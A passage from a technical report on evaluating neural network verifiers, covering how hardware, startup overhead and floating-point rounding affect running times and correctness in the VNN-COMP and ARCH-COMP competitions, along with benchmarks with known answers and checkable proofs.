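In this example with invented numbers, a team compares its new tool with three existing ones. One of them, the baseline, took 120 seconds on its authors' machine and takes 48 seconds on the team's machine, which gives a factor of 120 / 48 = 2.5. The team divides the published times for the other two tools by 2.5. Its new tool takes 45 seconds.

| Tool | Published time | Published time divided by 2.5 | Actual time on the team's machine |
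|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 120 s | 48 s | 48 s |
| Tool that mostly waits for memory | 100 s | 40 s | 72 s |
| Tool that mostly uses a graphics card | 90 s | 36 s | 164 s |
| New tool | none | none | 45 s |

After rescaling, the new tool appears to be slower than two of its three rivals. In reality, it is the fastest of the four.

The last column follows from how each tool spends its time. If p, m and g are the seconds that a tool spends on processor calculations, on waiting for memory and on the graphics card, and these do not overlap, then its time on another machine is

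p/s₁ + m/s₂ + g/s₃,

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the ratios by which the other machine is faster at each kind of work. In the example, the team's processor is 2.5 times as fast, its memory 1.25 times as fast, and its graphics card half as fast. The baseline uses only the processor, so it measures s₁ and nothing else. The second tool spent 20 seconds calculating and 80 waiting for memory, which becomes 8 + 64 = 72 seconds. The third spent 10 seconds on the processor and 80 on the graphics card, which becomes 4 + 160 = 164.

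A single factor for converting running times between machines is right for every tool only if one machine is faster by the same ratio at every kind of computation, or if all the tools divide their time among those kinds in the same way. Verifiers don't meet the second condition, because some spend most of their time in a commercial optimisation solver on the CPU, while others do almost all their work on the GPU.

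Even two tools that use the same card can need different factors, because a card's speed depends on the precision of the arithmetic. The developers of the verifier ERAN explain in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) that it uses 64-bit arithmetic, which can be up to 16 times slower than 32-bit arithmetic on some cards. ERAN also controls rounding errors, which takes four times as many operations, so it can be up to 64 times slower in total. A factor from a 32-bit tool would be useless for ERAN if the two machines had cards that handle 64-bit numbers differently.

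### What a running time measures

Wall-clock time is the time that passes between the start and end of a run. Processor time is the total time the processor's cores spend working on the run. A program that keeps four cores busy for one minute uses one minute of wall-clock time and four minutes of processor time.

The choice matters for JuliaReach's 66 seconds on the first TORA controller, because JuliaReach analysed its 240 boxes one after another. The boxes are independent, and the competition server's processor has 64 cores. If the boxes were spread evenly over all the cores, the run could take little more than a second of wall-clock time, while the processor time would stay at about 66 seconds or rise slightly. CROWN-Reach, which is built to run in parallel, took 2.9 seconds on the same instance. A table of wall-clock times therefore partly measures whether developers have programmed their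 tool to use several cores.

Competitions differ in whether they limit processor time or wall-clock time. SV-COMP allows each run 15 minutes of processor time on four processing units, so a tool that keeps all four busy reaches the limit after 3 minutes and 45 seconds. VNN-COMP limits wall-clock time. With a limit of 116 seconds for one ACAS Xu instance, a tool running on its machine with 64 virtual processors can use up to 7,424 seconds of processor time, about two hours. Finishing sooner by doing more work in parallel is therefore an advantage in VNN-COMP but a disadvantage in SV-COMP.

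Processor time is also a poor measure for tools that use a graphics card, since it leaves out the card's work. Wall-clock time is better for these tools, as long as the paper names the card.

How much a graphics card speeds up branch and bound depends on the number of subproblems. Suppose a card takes 10 milliseconds for one subproblem and 20 milliseconds for a batch of 1,000. It would then take 100 seconds to solve 10,000 subproblems one at a time, but only 0.2 seconds in batches. If the verifier needs only three subproblems to settle an instance, batching saves almost nothing, and an ordinary processor may finish first. A speedup measured on easy instances therefore does not apply to hard ones. The card's memory also limits the batch size, so a tool tuned for a card with 24 GB may have to use smaller batches on one with 16 GB, or it may run out of memory and solve nothing.

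Even on one machine, two runs of the same tool rarely take exactly the same time. Attacks such as PGD start from random points, parallel threads finish in a different order, and processors slow down when they get hot. On rented cloud machines, other customers' programs may compete for shared hardware. These effects matter most near the time limit. Bright took 98.5 seconds on one ACAS Xu instance with a limit of 116, so it would have timed out on a machine 18% slower. Anyone who claims a gain of a few per cent should therefore repeat the runs and report how much the times vary.

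The measuring program can also introduce errors. *Reliable Benchmarking: Requirements and Solutions* (Beyer, Löwe and Wendler, 2019) describes several and how to avoid them. A verifier often starts other programs, such as an optimisation solver, and a simple timer may miss their processor time or leave them running after the time limit. Two simultaneous runs on one machine can slow each other down if they share a core or a path to memory. A machine that runs out of memory may start to use its disk instead, which makes the times meaningless. The authors' tool, BenchExec, uses Linux control groups to measure and limit all the processes in a run together, and it can assign cores and memory to each run. SV-COMP uses BenchExec on a cluster of 168 identical machines, each with eight processing units and 33 GB of memory. A network fault put about a third of the cluster out of action during the 2026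 evaluation, but every tool still ran on the same hardware because the machines are identical.

### From participants' own machines to equal-cost machines

In the first VNN-COMP, in 2020, the teams ran their own tools and reported the times. Brix and colleagues call the results incomparable, because the machines ranged from 4 to 40 processors and from 16 to 756 GB of memory. In 2021, the organisers began running all the tools themselves on machines rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Each team could choose between a machine with 48 virtual processors and one with 8 virtual processors and a V100 graphics card. A virtual processor is usually one of two threads that share a physical core, so 48 of them usually correspond to 24 cores.

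The organisers offered teams a choice of machines at roughly equal prices, because any single machine would favour some tools. A machine without a graphics card would handicap tools designed for one, and a machine with a powerful card would waste money on tools that cannot use it. In 2022, every option except one small machine cost about three dollars an hour.

Ladner and colleagues list three options for 2026.

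| AWS machine | Virtual processors | Memory | Graphics card | Tools in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none | 3 |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB | 10 |
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB | 0 |

Equal cost is a sensible standard for a user who wants to know which verifier solves the most for a given amount of money, but it does not show a researcher which algorithm is better on the same machine. The provider sets the prices, which may not reflect how well a machine runs a verifier. The g5 machine has four times as many virtual processors as the p3, twice the memory and more memory on the graphics card, so it is unsurprising that nobody chose the p3.

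The p3 had already caused problems in 2021. ERAN needs both a strong processor and a strong graphics card, and its developers reported that one held up the other on that machine. The α,β-CROWN team also described the p3's processors as weak. α,β-CROWN uses a solver that runs on the processor for some benchmarks, and the team expected the solver to help more on a machine with both a strong processor and a strong graphics card. The g5 is much closer to that. An unchanged tool could therefore do better in the 2026 edition than in the 2021 edition because of the machine.

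Comparing the competition's results across years does not separate these causes. Brix and colleagues write that changing benchmarks and tools make it hard to track progress from year to year. The organisers carried one benchmark over from 2020 as an unscored extra, but so few of its instances remained unsolved that there was little room to measure further improvement. The available machines also changed. In 2022, the option without a graphics card went from 48 to 64 virtual processors, and the g5 became available.

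### Hardware and the 2026 ranking

The share of tools that ran on a graphics card rose from three of twelve in 2021 to ten of thirteen in 2026. In 2026, tools on the g5 took the top eight places, and the three tools that ran only on CPUs finished 9th (SuperSimple), 11th (nnenum) and 12th (SobolBox).

The three tools differ from the leaders in more than hardware, so their results don't show that a verifier needs a graphics card to succeed. SuperSimple could not solve an instance that needs splitting on any hardware, and SobolBox lost points for wrong answers. nnenum solved more ACAS Xu instances than five of the ten tools with a graphics card, but did much worse on some image benchmarks. Agate came last even though it ran on the g5.

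The 2021 results also suggest that the rankings depend on more than hardware. VeriNet came second without a graphics card, behind α,β-CROWN and ahead of two other tools that had one. In 2022, all of the top three used graphics cards. Either the methods that benefit from these cards had improved faster than others, or the new benchmarks suited them better, but the rankings cannot show which.

α,β-CROWN can run with or without a graphics card, so running it on both the m5 and the g5, with the same instances and time limits, could help show how much of its lead over nnenum comes from the hardware. If it solved nearly as many instances on the m5, the graphics card would explain little of that lead. Running nnenum on the g5 would complete the comparison, though it would have half as many virtual processors there. A team that proposes a new method for graphics cards should include a similar test,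 because a comparison with a tool that runs only on CPUs cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the hardware.

### Startup overhead

Before a verifier begins work, it has to load its libraries, start a program such as MATLAB or connect to the graphics card. Loading TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and connecting to the card can take about 5 seconds, according to Bak and colleagues. In VNN-COMP 2026, this startup overhead ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds, depending on the tool.

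The organisers estimate each tool's overhead by running the tool on trivial networks that need almost no verification and taking the shortest time over all instances. Since speed no longer earns extra points, they now use this figure only to adjust the time limits. The adjustment is important for a benchmark such as safeNLP, which has a 20-second limit. Without it, a tool with an overhead of 10.9 seconds would have 9.1 seconds left for verification, while one with an overhead of 0.9 seconds would have 19.1.

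Overhead can also change which tool appears faster. Suppose one tool takes 1.9 seconds in total, including 0.9 seconds of overhead, and another takes 11.4 seconds, including 10.9 seconds of overhead. By total time, the first is six times as fast. Without the overhead, the first takes 1.0 second on the instance and the second takes 0.5, so the second is twice as fast.

This correction becomes unreliable for very short times. If the second tool's startup varies by half a second from run to run, its corrected time could be anything from zero to one second. The 2021 rules therefore counted every corrected time below one second as one second, and treated times within 0.2 seconds of each other as equal. The same caution applies to papers that report times of a fraction of a second to several decimal places.

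A tool's shortest run may also use a different mode from some of its other runs. In 2021, some tools used the graphics card on certain benchmarks and only the processor on others, where they started faster. Subtracting the shorter overhead from every run left part of the graphics card's startup time in the results. Bak and colleagues therefore included a second set of scores, with a separate overhead for each mode. Brix and colleagues report that third place went to either ERAN or OVAL, depending on how the organisers measured overhead and decided which answers were correct.

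Whether to subtract overhead depends on the intended use. An engineer who checks one network after each change has to wait for the tool to start every time. A company that checks thousands of instances could start the tool once for all of them. PyRAT's 7.5-second overhead adds up to about 23 minutes over the 186 ACAS Xu instances if the tool restarts for each one. A paper should report the overhead separately, so that readers can add it or leave it out.

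Tools that compile code while running have another kind of overhead. JuliaReach and immrax, which uses the Python library JAX, can compile parts of a program on first use, which makes the first run much slower than later ones. In ARCH-COMP 2026, JuliaReach falsified two VerticalCAS instances in 0.0003 seconds each. It is unclear from the results tables whether the times include compilation. Anyone who reruns these tools should time both the first run and a repeated run, since only one may match the published figure.

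### The same server in 2025 and 2026

Results from different years can be compared more directly in ARCH-COMP than in VNN-COMP. The 2026 edition of ARCH-COMP kept the 12 benchmarks and the server from 2025, so Sasaki and colleagues could compare the two years directly. The biggest changes were in JuliaReach.

| Benchmark | JuliaReach in 2025 | JuliaReach in 2026 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, first controller | 232 s | 66 s | 3.5 times |
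| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 40 min | 14 min | 2.9 times |
| Single pendulum | 11 s | 4 s | 2.7 times |
| Unicycle | 16 s | 7 s | 2.3 times |

The other three tools' times were broadly the same in both years, which would be unlikely if the server had become two or three times as fast. JuliaReach's gain must therefore come from its software or settings.

The speed-up does not show that JuliaReach has a better algorithm. Its developers rewrote their Taylor model libraries partly because recent changes to the Julia compiler had made the existing code much slower. If that slowdown had already affected the 2025 runs, part of the speed-up only restored earlier performance. Checking this would require running the old libraries with both the old and the new compiler on the same server.

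Results from 2023, the first year in which all tools in the category ran on the same machine, support this caution. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that JuliaReach took 0.98 seconds on attitude control. In 2026, it took 7.2 seconds, although its developers had chosen a looser error tolerance and a lower polynomial order, both of which should save time. JuliaReach has thus become slower on at least one task, though faster on others.

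On the first TORA controller, its time fell from 1,491 seconds in 2023 to 232 in 2025 and 66 in 2026, a 23-fold speed-up. In the 2024 report, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues already cite this benchmark as an example of speed-ups of up to ten times over the previous year. The initial set and the number of boxes were the same in 2023 and 2026, but the settings changed, as they did for the unicycle. The error tolerance rose from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.03, and the order of the polynomials fell from 8 to 3 in time and from 3 to 1 in space, which leaves fewer terms to calculate. To credit the code with such a gain, a reader would first have to rerun the new version with the old settings.

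Unlike VNN-COMP's equal-cost machines, ARCH-COMP's server may also disadvantage tools that can use a graphics card. It has a 64-core AMD processor and 995 GB of memory, but the published specification lists no graphics card. CROWN-Reach and immrax can both use one, so their times might be lower on another machine.

### Crossing old and new tools with old and new machines

Running old and new verifiers on the same machine shows how much the software has improved on that machine. Estimating the hardware's contribution as well requires running both generations of verifiers on both old and new machines.

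In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solvers from about twenty years earlier on modern hardware, and compared them with modern solvers running on hardware about twenty years old. They concluded that progress in algorithms had contributed at least as much to SAT solving as progress in hardware.

The design also shows why "how much came from hardware?" may not have a single answer. Here is an invented example with two verifiers.

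| | Old machine | New machine | Speed-up from the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 1,000 s | 250 s | 4 times |
| New tool | 100 s | 5 s | 20 times |
| Speed-up from the tool | 10 times | 50 times | |

The total speed-up is 1,000 / 5 = 200 times. Changing the machine first splits this into 4 × 50, and changing the tool first splits it into 10 × 20. Both splits are correct. The new machine speeds up the new tool more than the old one because only the new tool can use the graphics card. To report one number for each change, a paper can use the geometric mean of its two possible values. This gives √(4 × 20) ≈ 8.9 for the machine and √(10 × 50) ≈ 22.4 for the tool, and their product is again 200. Printing all four times is still better, because the means don't show how much the speed-up from one change depends on the other.

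For neural network verifiers, VNN-COMP has most of the necessary material. The p3 machine was available in 2021 and again in 2026, and the 2021 report identifies the exact version of α,β-CROWN that competed. A researcher could run that version and the 2026 version on both the p3 and the g5, using instances that both versions can read. Two practical obstacles are that the old code may need libraries that do not support a newer graphics card, and that each version has settings for its own year's benchmarks. Running instances from both years would at least show whether the result depends on those settings.

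Old tools on old machines will often hit the time limit, and an exact speed-up can't be calculated without knowing how long the run would have taken. In that case, the four cells of the table should contain the number of instances solved within the limit.

### Containers, licences and evaluation platforms

Reruns are only possible if the old software still works. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs, so it can run on another machine without a new installation. *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026) describes a system to which participants submit the scripts that run their tool and a Dockerfile, which contains instructions for building a container. The system runs every submission on the same hardware and copies the code and results to a public archive.

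A container fixes the software inside it but not the machine or the graphics card driver, so it makes a run repeatable but does not make its running time comparable across machines. The recipe for building a container can also produce a different one later if it downloads the latest version of a library. Authors should therefore specify exact versions or archive the finished container. SV-COMP stores each tool in a public archive under a permanent identifier and also publishes the versions of its own measuring software.

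Licences are a further obstacle. Of the six highest-placed tools in VNN-COMP 2026, only Vibecheck needs no external licence.

| Tool | Place in 2026 | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | Gurobi, for some benchmarks |
| Vibecheck | 2 | none |
| PyRAT | 3 | closed-source licence from CEA, the French institute that develops it |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | Gurobi |
| NNV | 5 | MATLAB |
| CORA | 6 | MATLAB |

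VNN-COMP requires a tool's installation scripts to obtain any licences it needs, such as one for Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. This lets the organisers run the tool, but a researcher elsewhere may still be unable to get the licence. If a team leaves out a tool for this reason, its paper should say so, or readers may assume that the tool failed. SV-COMP is stricter and requires a tool's licence to allow anyone to reproduce and evaluate the tool and publish the results.

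Until 2026, a team that wanted to test its tool under VNN-COMP's conditions depended on the organisers' AWS account. Running one tool on 30 benchmarks for six hours each would cost about 540 dollars at three dollars an hour, and most teams need several test runs. Ladner and colleagues have now published the evaluation platform so that anyone can install it on a local server. It runs the benchmarks inside a Docker container, the same way it does on an AWS machine.

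The platform also lets authors who never enter the competition run several published tools on their own server with the competition's scripts and compare the times directly. Those times are still not comparable with the official ones, because the local machine may have a different processor or graphics card. The time limits, such as 116 seconds for an ACAS Xu instance, also allow more work on a fast server than on a slow one. A few instances may get a different answer if rounding differs between machines.

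The organisers hope that the platform will make it easier to stop using AWS. Running times on a new set of machines would not be comparable with earlier results unless someone ran at least a few of the 2026 tools on both the old and new machines. These should include one tool that runs only on CPUs and several that use GPUs in different ways, because a conversion factor measured with a single tool would again be right only for that tool.

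## Checking that the reported answers are correct

A mistake in a verifier often makes it faster. In the toy aircraft network from the start of this report, a lies between 11 and 27 and b between 5 and 11. Interval arithmetic therefore bounds a − b by 27 − 5 = 22, and the verifier has to split the box to prove a limit of 20. Suppose a programmer mistakenly subtracts the highest value of b instead of the lowest. The bound becomes 27 − 11 = 16, and the verifier proves the limit without splitting. Since 16 is also the true maximum, a test on this network would not reveal the mistake.

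If b is instead ReLU(12 − x − y), it lies between 1 and 7 over the same box. The faulty program computes 27 − 7 = 20 and again reports the limit as proved without splitting. But at x = 6 and y = 5, the output is 27 − 1 = 26, so the property is false.

Bounds that are too narrow close subproblems early, so this kind of bug produces more solved instances and shorter times, just as a better method would. A program that printed "unsat" without reading the network would be right on 139 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances and 59 of the 60 in LinearizeNN. VNN-COMP discourages guessing by heavily penalizing wrong answers, but a paper that only counts solved instances applies no such penalty.

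### Which answers others can check

For most instances, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. If two tools disagree, VNN-COMP requires the one that reports a violation to prove it with a counterexample. If the counterexample violates the property when the organisers run it, every tool that answered "unsat" is wrong. If no tool provides a valid counterexample, VNN-COMP accepts the "unsat" answers.

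The two kinds of answer are therefore checked very differently. In the regular track of 2026, Ladner and colleagues credited α,β-CROWN with 3,164 answers. They had checked 1,182 of these by running the counterexamples, but accepted the other 1,982, all "unsat", because no other verifier had refuted them.

No tool found a counterexample on any of the 484 instances in NN4Sys, ViT, VGGNet16 and YOLO, so the organisers could not refute an "unsat" answer on these benchmarks. A program that always prints "unsat" would have scored 200 out of 200 on ViT, the same as Act. Act's proofs may be correct, but the competition could not have detected it if they were wrong.

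Agreement between tools is some evidence that an answer is correct, and it is stronger evidence when the tools are more independent. SuperSimple computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA, a library from the α,β-CROWN team that α,β-CROWN also uses. An error in the library could therefore give both tools the same wrong answer. PyRAT computes its bounds with separate code based on zonotopes, a family of geometric shapes, so its agreement with α,β-CROWN is stronger evidence.

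Some "unsat" answers are not presented as proofs. NNV and N2v, like SobolBox, have a mode without a strict guarantee. Their mode uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives only a probability that the property holds. Rounding errors are another limitation. PyRAT's developers claim protection against them for calculations on a CPU, but in 2026 they entered it on a machine with a graphics card. A paper should therefore state which mode produced each "unsat" answer.

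Developers can look for wrong bounds without knowing any correct answers. They run the network on sample inputs and check that every neuron's value lies within its computed bounds. In the second example above, the faulty program gives an upper bound of 20, but a run at x = 6 and y = 5 gives 26. Act includes such a check. A value clearly outside its bounds shows an error, though sampling can miss errors.

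### How rounding changes an output

Two computers can calculate different outputs from the same input, so running a counterexample through the network may not settle whether it is correct. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each operation, so the order of the operations can change the output.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and computes an output as the sum of 100, 0.4 and −100. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and the output is 0. If it adds 100 and −100 first, the output is 0.4. If the property requires the output to be at most 0.3, the input satisfies it in the first order and violates it in the second.

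The same happens in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, with much smaller differences.

| Order of addition | Computed result | At most 0.6? |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 | 0.6000000000000001 | no |
| 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) | 0.6 | yes |

A neuron in an image classifier may add up thousands of terms, which a graphics card divides among many threads and a CPU may group differently. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, add that fast methods for convolutional layers rearrange the calculation, so the output also depends on which method a program uses. An ONNX file does not record these details, so two programs can follow it correctly and produce outputs that differ in the last digits.

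### Counterexamples that worked on only one machine

This problem affected the competition's results in 2025. In November, Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another, which the organisers had not noticed in earlier years. The organisers published two sets of results. For the official ranking, they accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property when they ran it themselves. For the other set, they allowed a tolerance of 0.000001.

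The tolerance changed the ranking only by swapping NNV and nnenum, which were fifth and sixth without it. NNV's score fell from 796.4 to 697.3, while nnenum's rose only from 740.3 to 740.8.

The change is much larger than the ranking shows. In the totals that Kaulen and colleagues give for the regular track, every tool has the same number of credited counterexamples in both sets, so the difference is in the "unsat" answers.

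| Tool | Incorrect, no tolerance | Incorrect, with tolerance | Fall in credited "unsat" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 382 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each tool gained as many incorrect answers as it lost credited "unsat" answers, so the tolerance turned 433 "unsat" answers from correct to incorrect, presumably because it allowed borderline counterexamples from other tools to refute them. Many of SobolBox's 382 may really have been wrong, since they were based on sampling. For the other 51, it is unclear from the totals whether the proof was wrong or the counterexample was valid only because of the tolerance.

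### The 2026 rule

A tolerance can make a true property appear false. The original toy aircraft network has a maximum output of exactly 16, at x = 6 and y = 5, so the property that the output never exceeds 16 is true. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, an output above 15.9999 is enough to violate it, so this corner of the box counts as a counterexample. A verifier that correctly proved the property would be marked wrong.

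A tolerance on the inputs causes the same problem. The point x = 6.0001 and y = 5 gives an output of 16.0001, which exceeds the limit, but it lies outside the box.

Ladner and colleagues therefore changed the procedure in 2026.

1. They take only the input from the tool's counterexample file and ignore any output listed there.
2. They check that the input meets the original constraints exactly, with no tolerance.
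3. They run the network on this input with fixed software versions, including ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, on the CPU of the machine type that the tool's team chose.
4. If the output also meets the description of a counterexample exactly, the "sat" answer is correct, and any tool that answered "unsat" is wrong.
5. If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the answer goes into a separate class. It earns points and avoids the penalty, but it cannot be used against an "unsat" answer from another tool.
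6. Any other "sat" answer counts as incorrect.

The organisers describe the fifth step slightly inconsistently. They first write that only exact counterexamples receive the regular score, but later write that the separate class receives full points.

Under this rule, a proof that the toy network never exceeds 16 is safe. A tool that submitted x = 6 and y = 5 would still earn points for a wrong answer. The organisers accept this because the alternative would penalise tools for valid counterexamples whose outputs differ slightly in the reference run. So a "sat" answer credited in 2026 does not always mean that the property is false.

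The reference run also rounds its results, so it cannot settle every borderline case. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that using the same software every time makes the decision repeatable, but that the decision still depends on the implementation. Teams can also choose between machines with different CPUs, so two tools could in principle get different results for the same borderline input.

A fixed tolerance is also stricter for networks with larger outputs. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1,500 are about 0.00012 apart, so a single rounding step can put an output of that size outside a tolerance of 0.0001. For a network whose outputs are probabilities between 0 and 1, the same tolerance is more than a thousand times larger than a rounding step.

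Authors can avoid most of these disputes by reporting how far each counterexample breaks the condition. On the toy network with a limit of 15, the corner breaks the condition by 1, which no normal rounding difference could reverse. A search that finds a counterexample with a tiny margin can continue from there to look for one with a larger margin. For a small ReLU network, authors can also evaluate the input with exact fractions, because the calculation uses only multiplication, addition and comparison with zero. That would show whether the network as a mathematical function violates the property, though a program that rounds may still give a different output.

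### Instances with known answers

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester created SAT ReLU to test verifiers for bugs. He started with 100 random logic formulas, each with 2 to 100 true-or-false variables and one to five times as many clauses. A clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", and a formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes all its clauses true. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. Manino turned each formula into a network with one hidden layer and one input per variable, where 0 means false and 1 means true.

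The network has one hidden neuron per clause, two more per variable, and two outputs. One construction that matches these numbers works as follows. The clause "A or not B or C" is false only if A = 0, B = 1 and C = 0. With x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the three variables, the neuron

ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

is 1 in that case and 0 for every other combination of zeros and ones. The first output is

y₁ = 1 − (sum of all clause neurons),

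so y₁ reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

However, a verifier treats the inputs as real numbers between 0 and 1. If every input is 0.5, all the clause neurons are 0 and y₁ = 1, even for a formula that is not satisfiable. The second output rules out such inputs. For each variable, it adds

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1),

which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. A counterexample must have y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, so it exists only if the formula is satisfiable. The correct answer is "sat" for 50 instances and "unsat" for the other 50.

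With this construction, y₁ can never exceed 1, so a real counterexample meets the condition with no margin. An input of 0.99999 in place of 1 gives y₂ = 0.00001, which fails the exact test. A verifier whose rounding errors push its upper bound on y₁ just below 1 would wrongly answer "unsat". The benchmark is therefore a demanding test of numerical accuracy, but each network has only one hidden layer and cannot reveal bugs in, for instance, the treatment of convolutions.

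SoundnessBench covers more types of layer. The α,β-CROWN team designed it for cases in which a tool claims to have proved a difficult instance and no other tool can find a counterexample. It has 60 instances on two networks, a simple feedforward network and a residual network, in which some connections skip layers. The team planted counterexamples in some instances and made them hard to find with standard attacks such as PGD. If a tool answers "unsat" on one of these, the team knows the answer is wrong even if every other tool missed the violation.

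The table shows the 2026 results of the six tools that scored on both benchmarks and had proofs in each.

| Tool | SAT ReLU: proven | Counterexamples | Penalised | SoundnessBench: proven | Counterexamples | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 50 | 0 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
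| CORA | 50 | 49 | 1 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 31 | 34 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

SuperSimple, which searches with PGD, found all 662 of the counterexamples that any tool found in safeNLP but none of those in SoundnessBench, which suggests that SoundnessBench's counterexamples were successfully hidden. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples in SoundnessBench, so at least three quarters of its instances are violated.

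NeuralSAT made no mistakes on SAT ReLU but had eight penalised answers on SoundnessBench, so success on one set of known answers is not enough to show that a tool is correct. Even within one kind of network, a test with 50 violated instances can miss a rare bug. If a bug produces a false proof on 5% of violated instances at random, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. For a bug that affects 1% of them, the chance is about 61%. Instances on which a tool times out don't show whether its answers are correct. CORA found no counterexamples and made no false claims on SoundnessBench, but it might have made some false claims with more time.

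The competition does not yet make full use of the known answers. In 2025 and 2026, the organisers planned to explore using them as the ground truth in future editions. For now, a false proof on a planted instance still counts as correct unless some tool finds the counterexample. Researchers who use these benchmarks in a paper can compare every answer with the known one.

### Reading the counts of incorrect results

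Ladner and colleagues counted 1,135 incorrect results in the regular track of 2026.

| Tool | Incorrect results | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 in safeNLP, the rest in 16 others |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 in safeNLP, 8 in SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 in safeNLP, 4 in three others |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| Act | 10 | 7 in distribution shifts, 3 in ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
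| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, N2v and Bright had none.

These counts include "sat" answers whose counterexample was missing or invalid. Such answers are much less serious than false proofs, because the tool may have found a real violation and written it to the file incorrectly. For example, the organisers did not credit Agate with any counterexamples in any benchmark because of its last-minute bug. Anyone who read its 955 incorrect results as false proofs would wrongly conclude that it computes bounds incorrectly.

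For other tools, the totals only narrow down the possible reasons for the penalties. Of the 72 instances in the distribution-shift benchmark, where a second network distorts the images before a classifier reads them, 64 hold and 8 are violated. Act proved all 64 and found one counterexample, so its seven penalised answers concern the other seven violated instances. If Act answered "unsat" on them, its 200 uncontested proofs on ViT are more suspect. If it answered "sat" with faulty counterexamples, the penalties are little evidence about its proofs. The organisers have published the result files, so readers can look up the original answers.

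The counts also depend on the rule for validating counterexamples. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same commit of NeuralSAT's code. Unless the 2026 entry was left over from 2025, the same program had 5 incorrect results in 2025, or 17 with the tolerance, and 94 in 2026. Most of the increase came from safeNLP, as did most of nnenum's 58 incorrect results in 2026, up from none in 2025. The tools probably submitted inputs that rounding had pushed just outside the allowed box, which the 2026 rule no longer accepts. These counts are therefore not good evidence that either tool has become less sound.

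### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can make its "unsat" answers checkable by recording why each part of the problem contains no counterexample. A separate, much simpler program then checks each step.

The small network that Swisa and Katz used to explain splitting can show how this works. Its output is −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1. Suppose we want to know whether the output can be 0.5 or more. Intervals alone give an upper bound of 1, which is too high to rule this out. A proof can instead treat each combination of neuron states separately.

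| First neuron | Second neuron | Output | Inequalities to add | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0 | none | 0 |
| inactive | active | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ ≤ 0 and −x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | −2x₁ | −x₁ ≤ 0, multiplied by 2 | 0 |
| active | active | −x₁ − x₂ | −x₁ ≤ 0 and −x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 |

The inequalities come from the input box and the state of the first neuron. In the third row, for example, an active first neuron means that x₁ is not negative, so −2x₁ cannot be positive. The verifier may need a long search to find the right inequalities and multipliers, but the checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the four rows cover every case. It can do this with exact fractions, so it will reject a proof that is wrong because of rounding errors in the verifier.

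Such a proof removes the need to trust the code that chooses splits, computes bounds on a graphics card or calls a commercial solver. The reader still has to trust the checker and the program that reads the network and property files. If both programs misread the property in the same way, the proof will be valid but will be about the wrong property.

The main difficulty is the size of the proofs. If a verifier splits an instance into one million subproblems, and each needs 600 multipliers of 8 bytes, the proof would take up 4.8 GB, and the checker would have to go through all of it. A verifier that deletes finished subproblems to save memory would also have to keep or write out information it normally discards. Combining subproblems that share the same argument can shorten proofs, but finding such arguments takes time.

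Research on these proofs is growing, and NeuralSAT's developers published *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* in 2026. The VNN-COMP organisers describe mandatory proofs for "unsat" answers as a long-term goal, so the 2026 results do not show how many instances the tools could have solved if proofs had been required. A paper about a proof-producing verifier should report its running time with and without proof recording, the size of the proofs, the checking time, and how many proofs the checker accepted within the time limit. The number accepted matters because an answer whose proof is too large to check offers no more assurance than an "unsat" answer without a proof.

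### Verifying the program that runs

Even a correct proof may not apply to the deployed program, because most proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, whereas the program rounds numbers as it computes.

Manino and colleagues illustrate the difference between real and 32-bit arithmetic with SoftSign, an activation function that computes x / (|x| + 1). Over the real numbers, a larger input never gives a smaller output, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does.

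| Input | Denominator before rounding | Denominator after rounding | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000286 | 16.00000286 | 16.00000381 | 0.93749994 |

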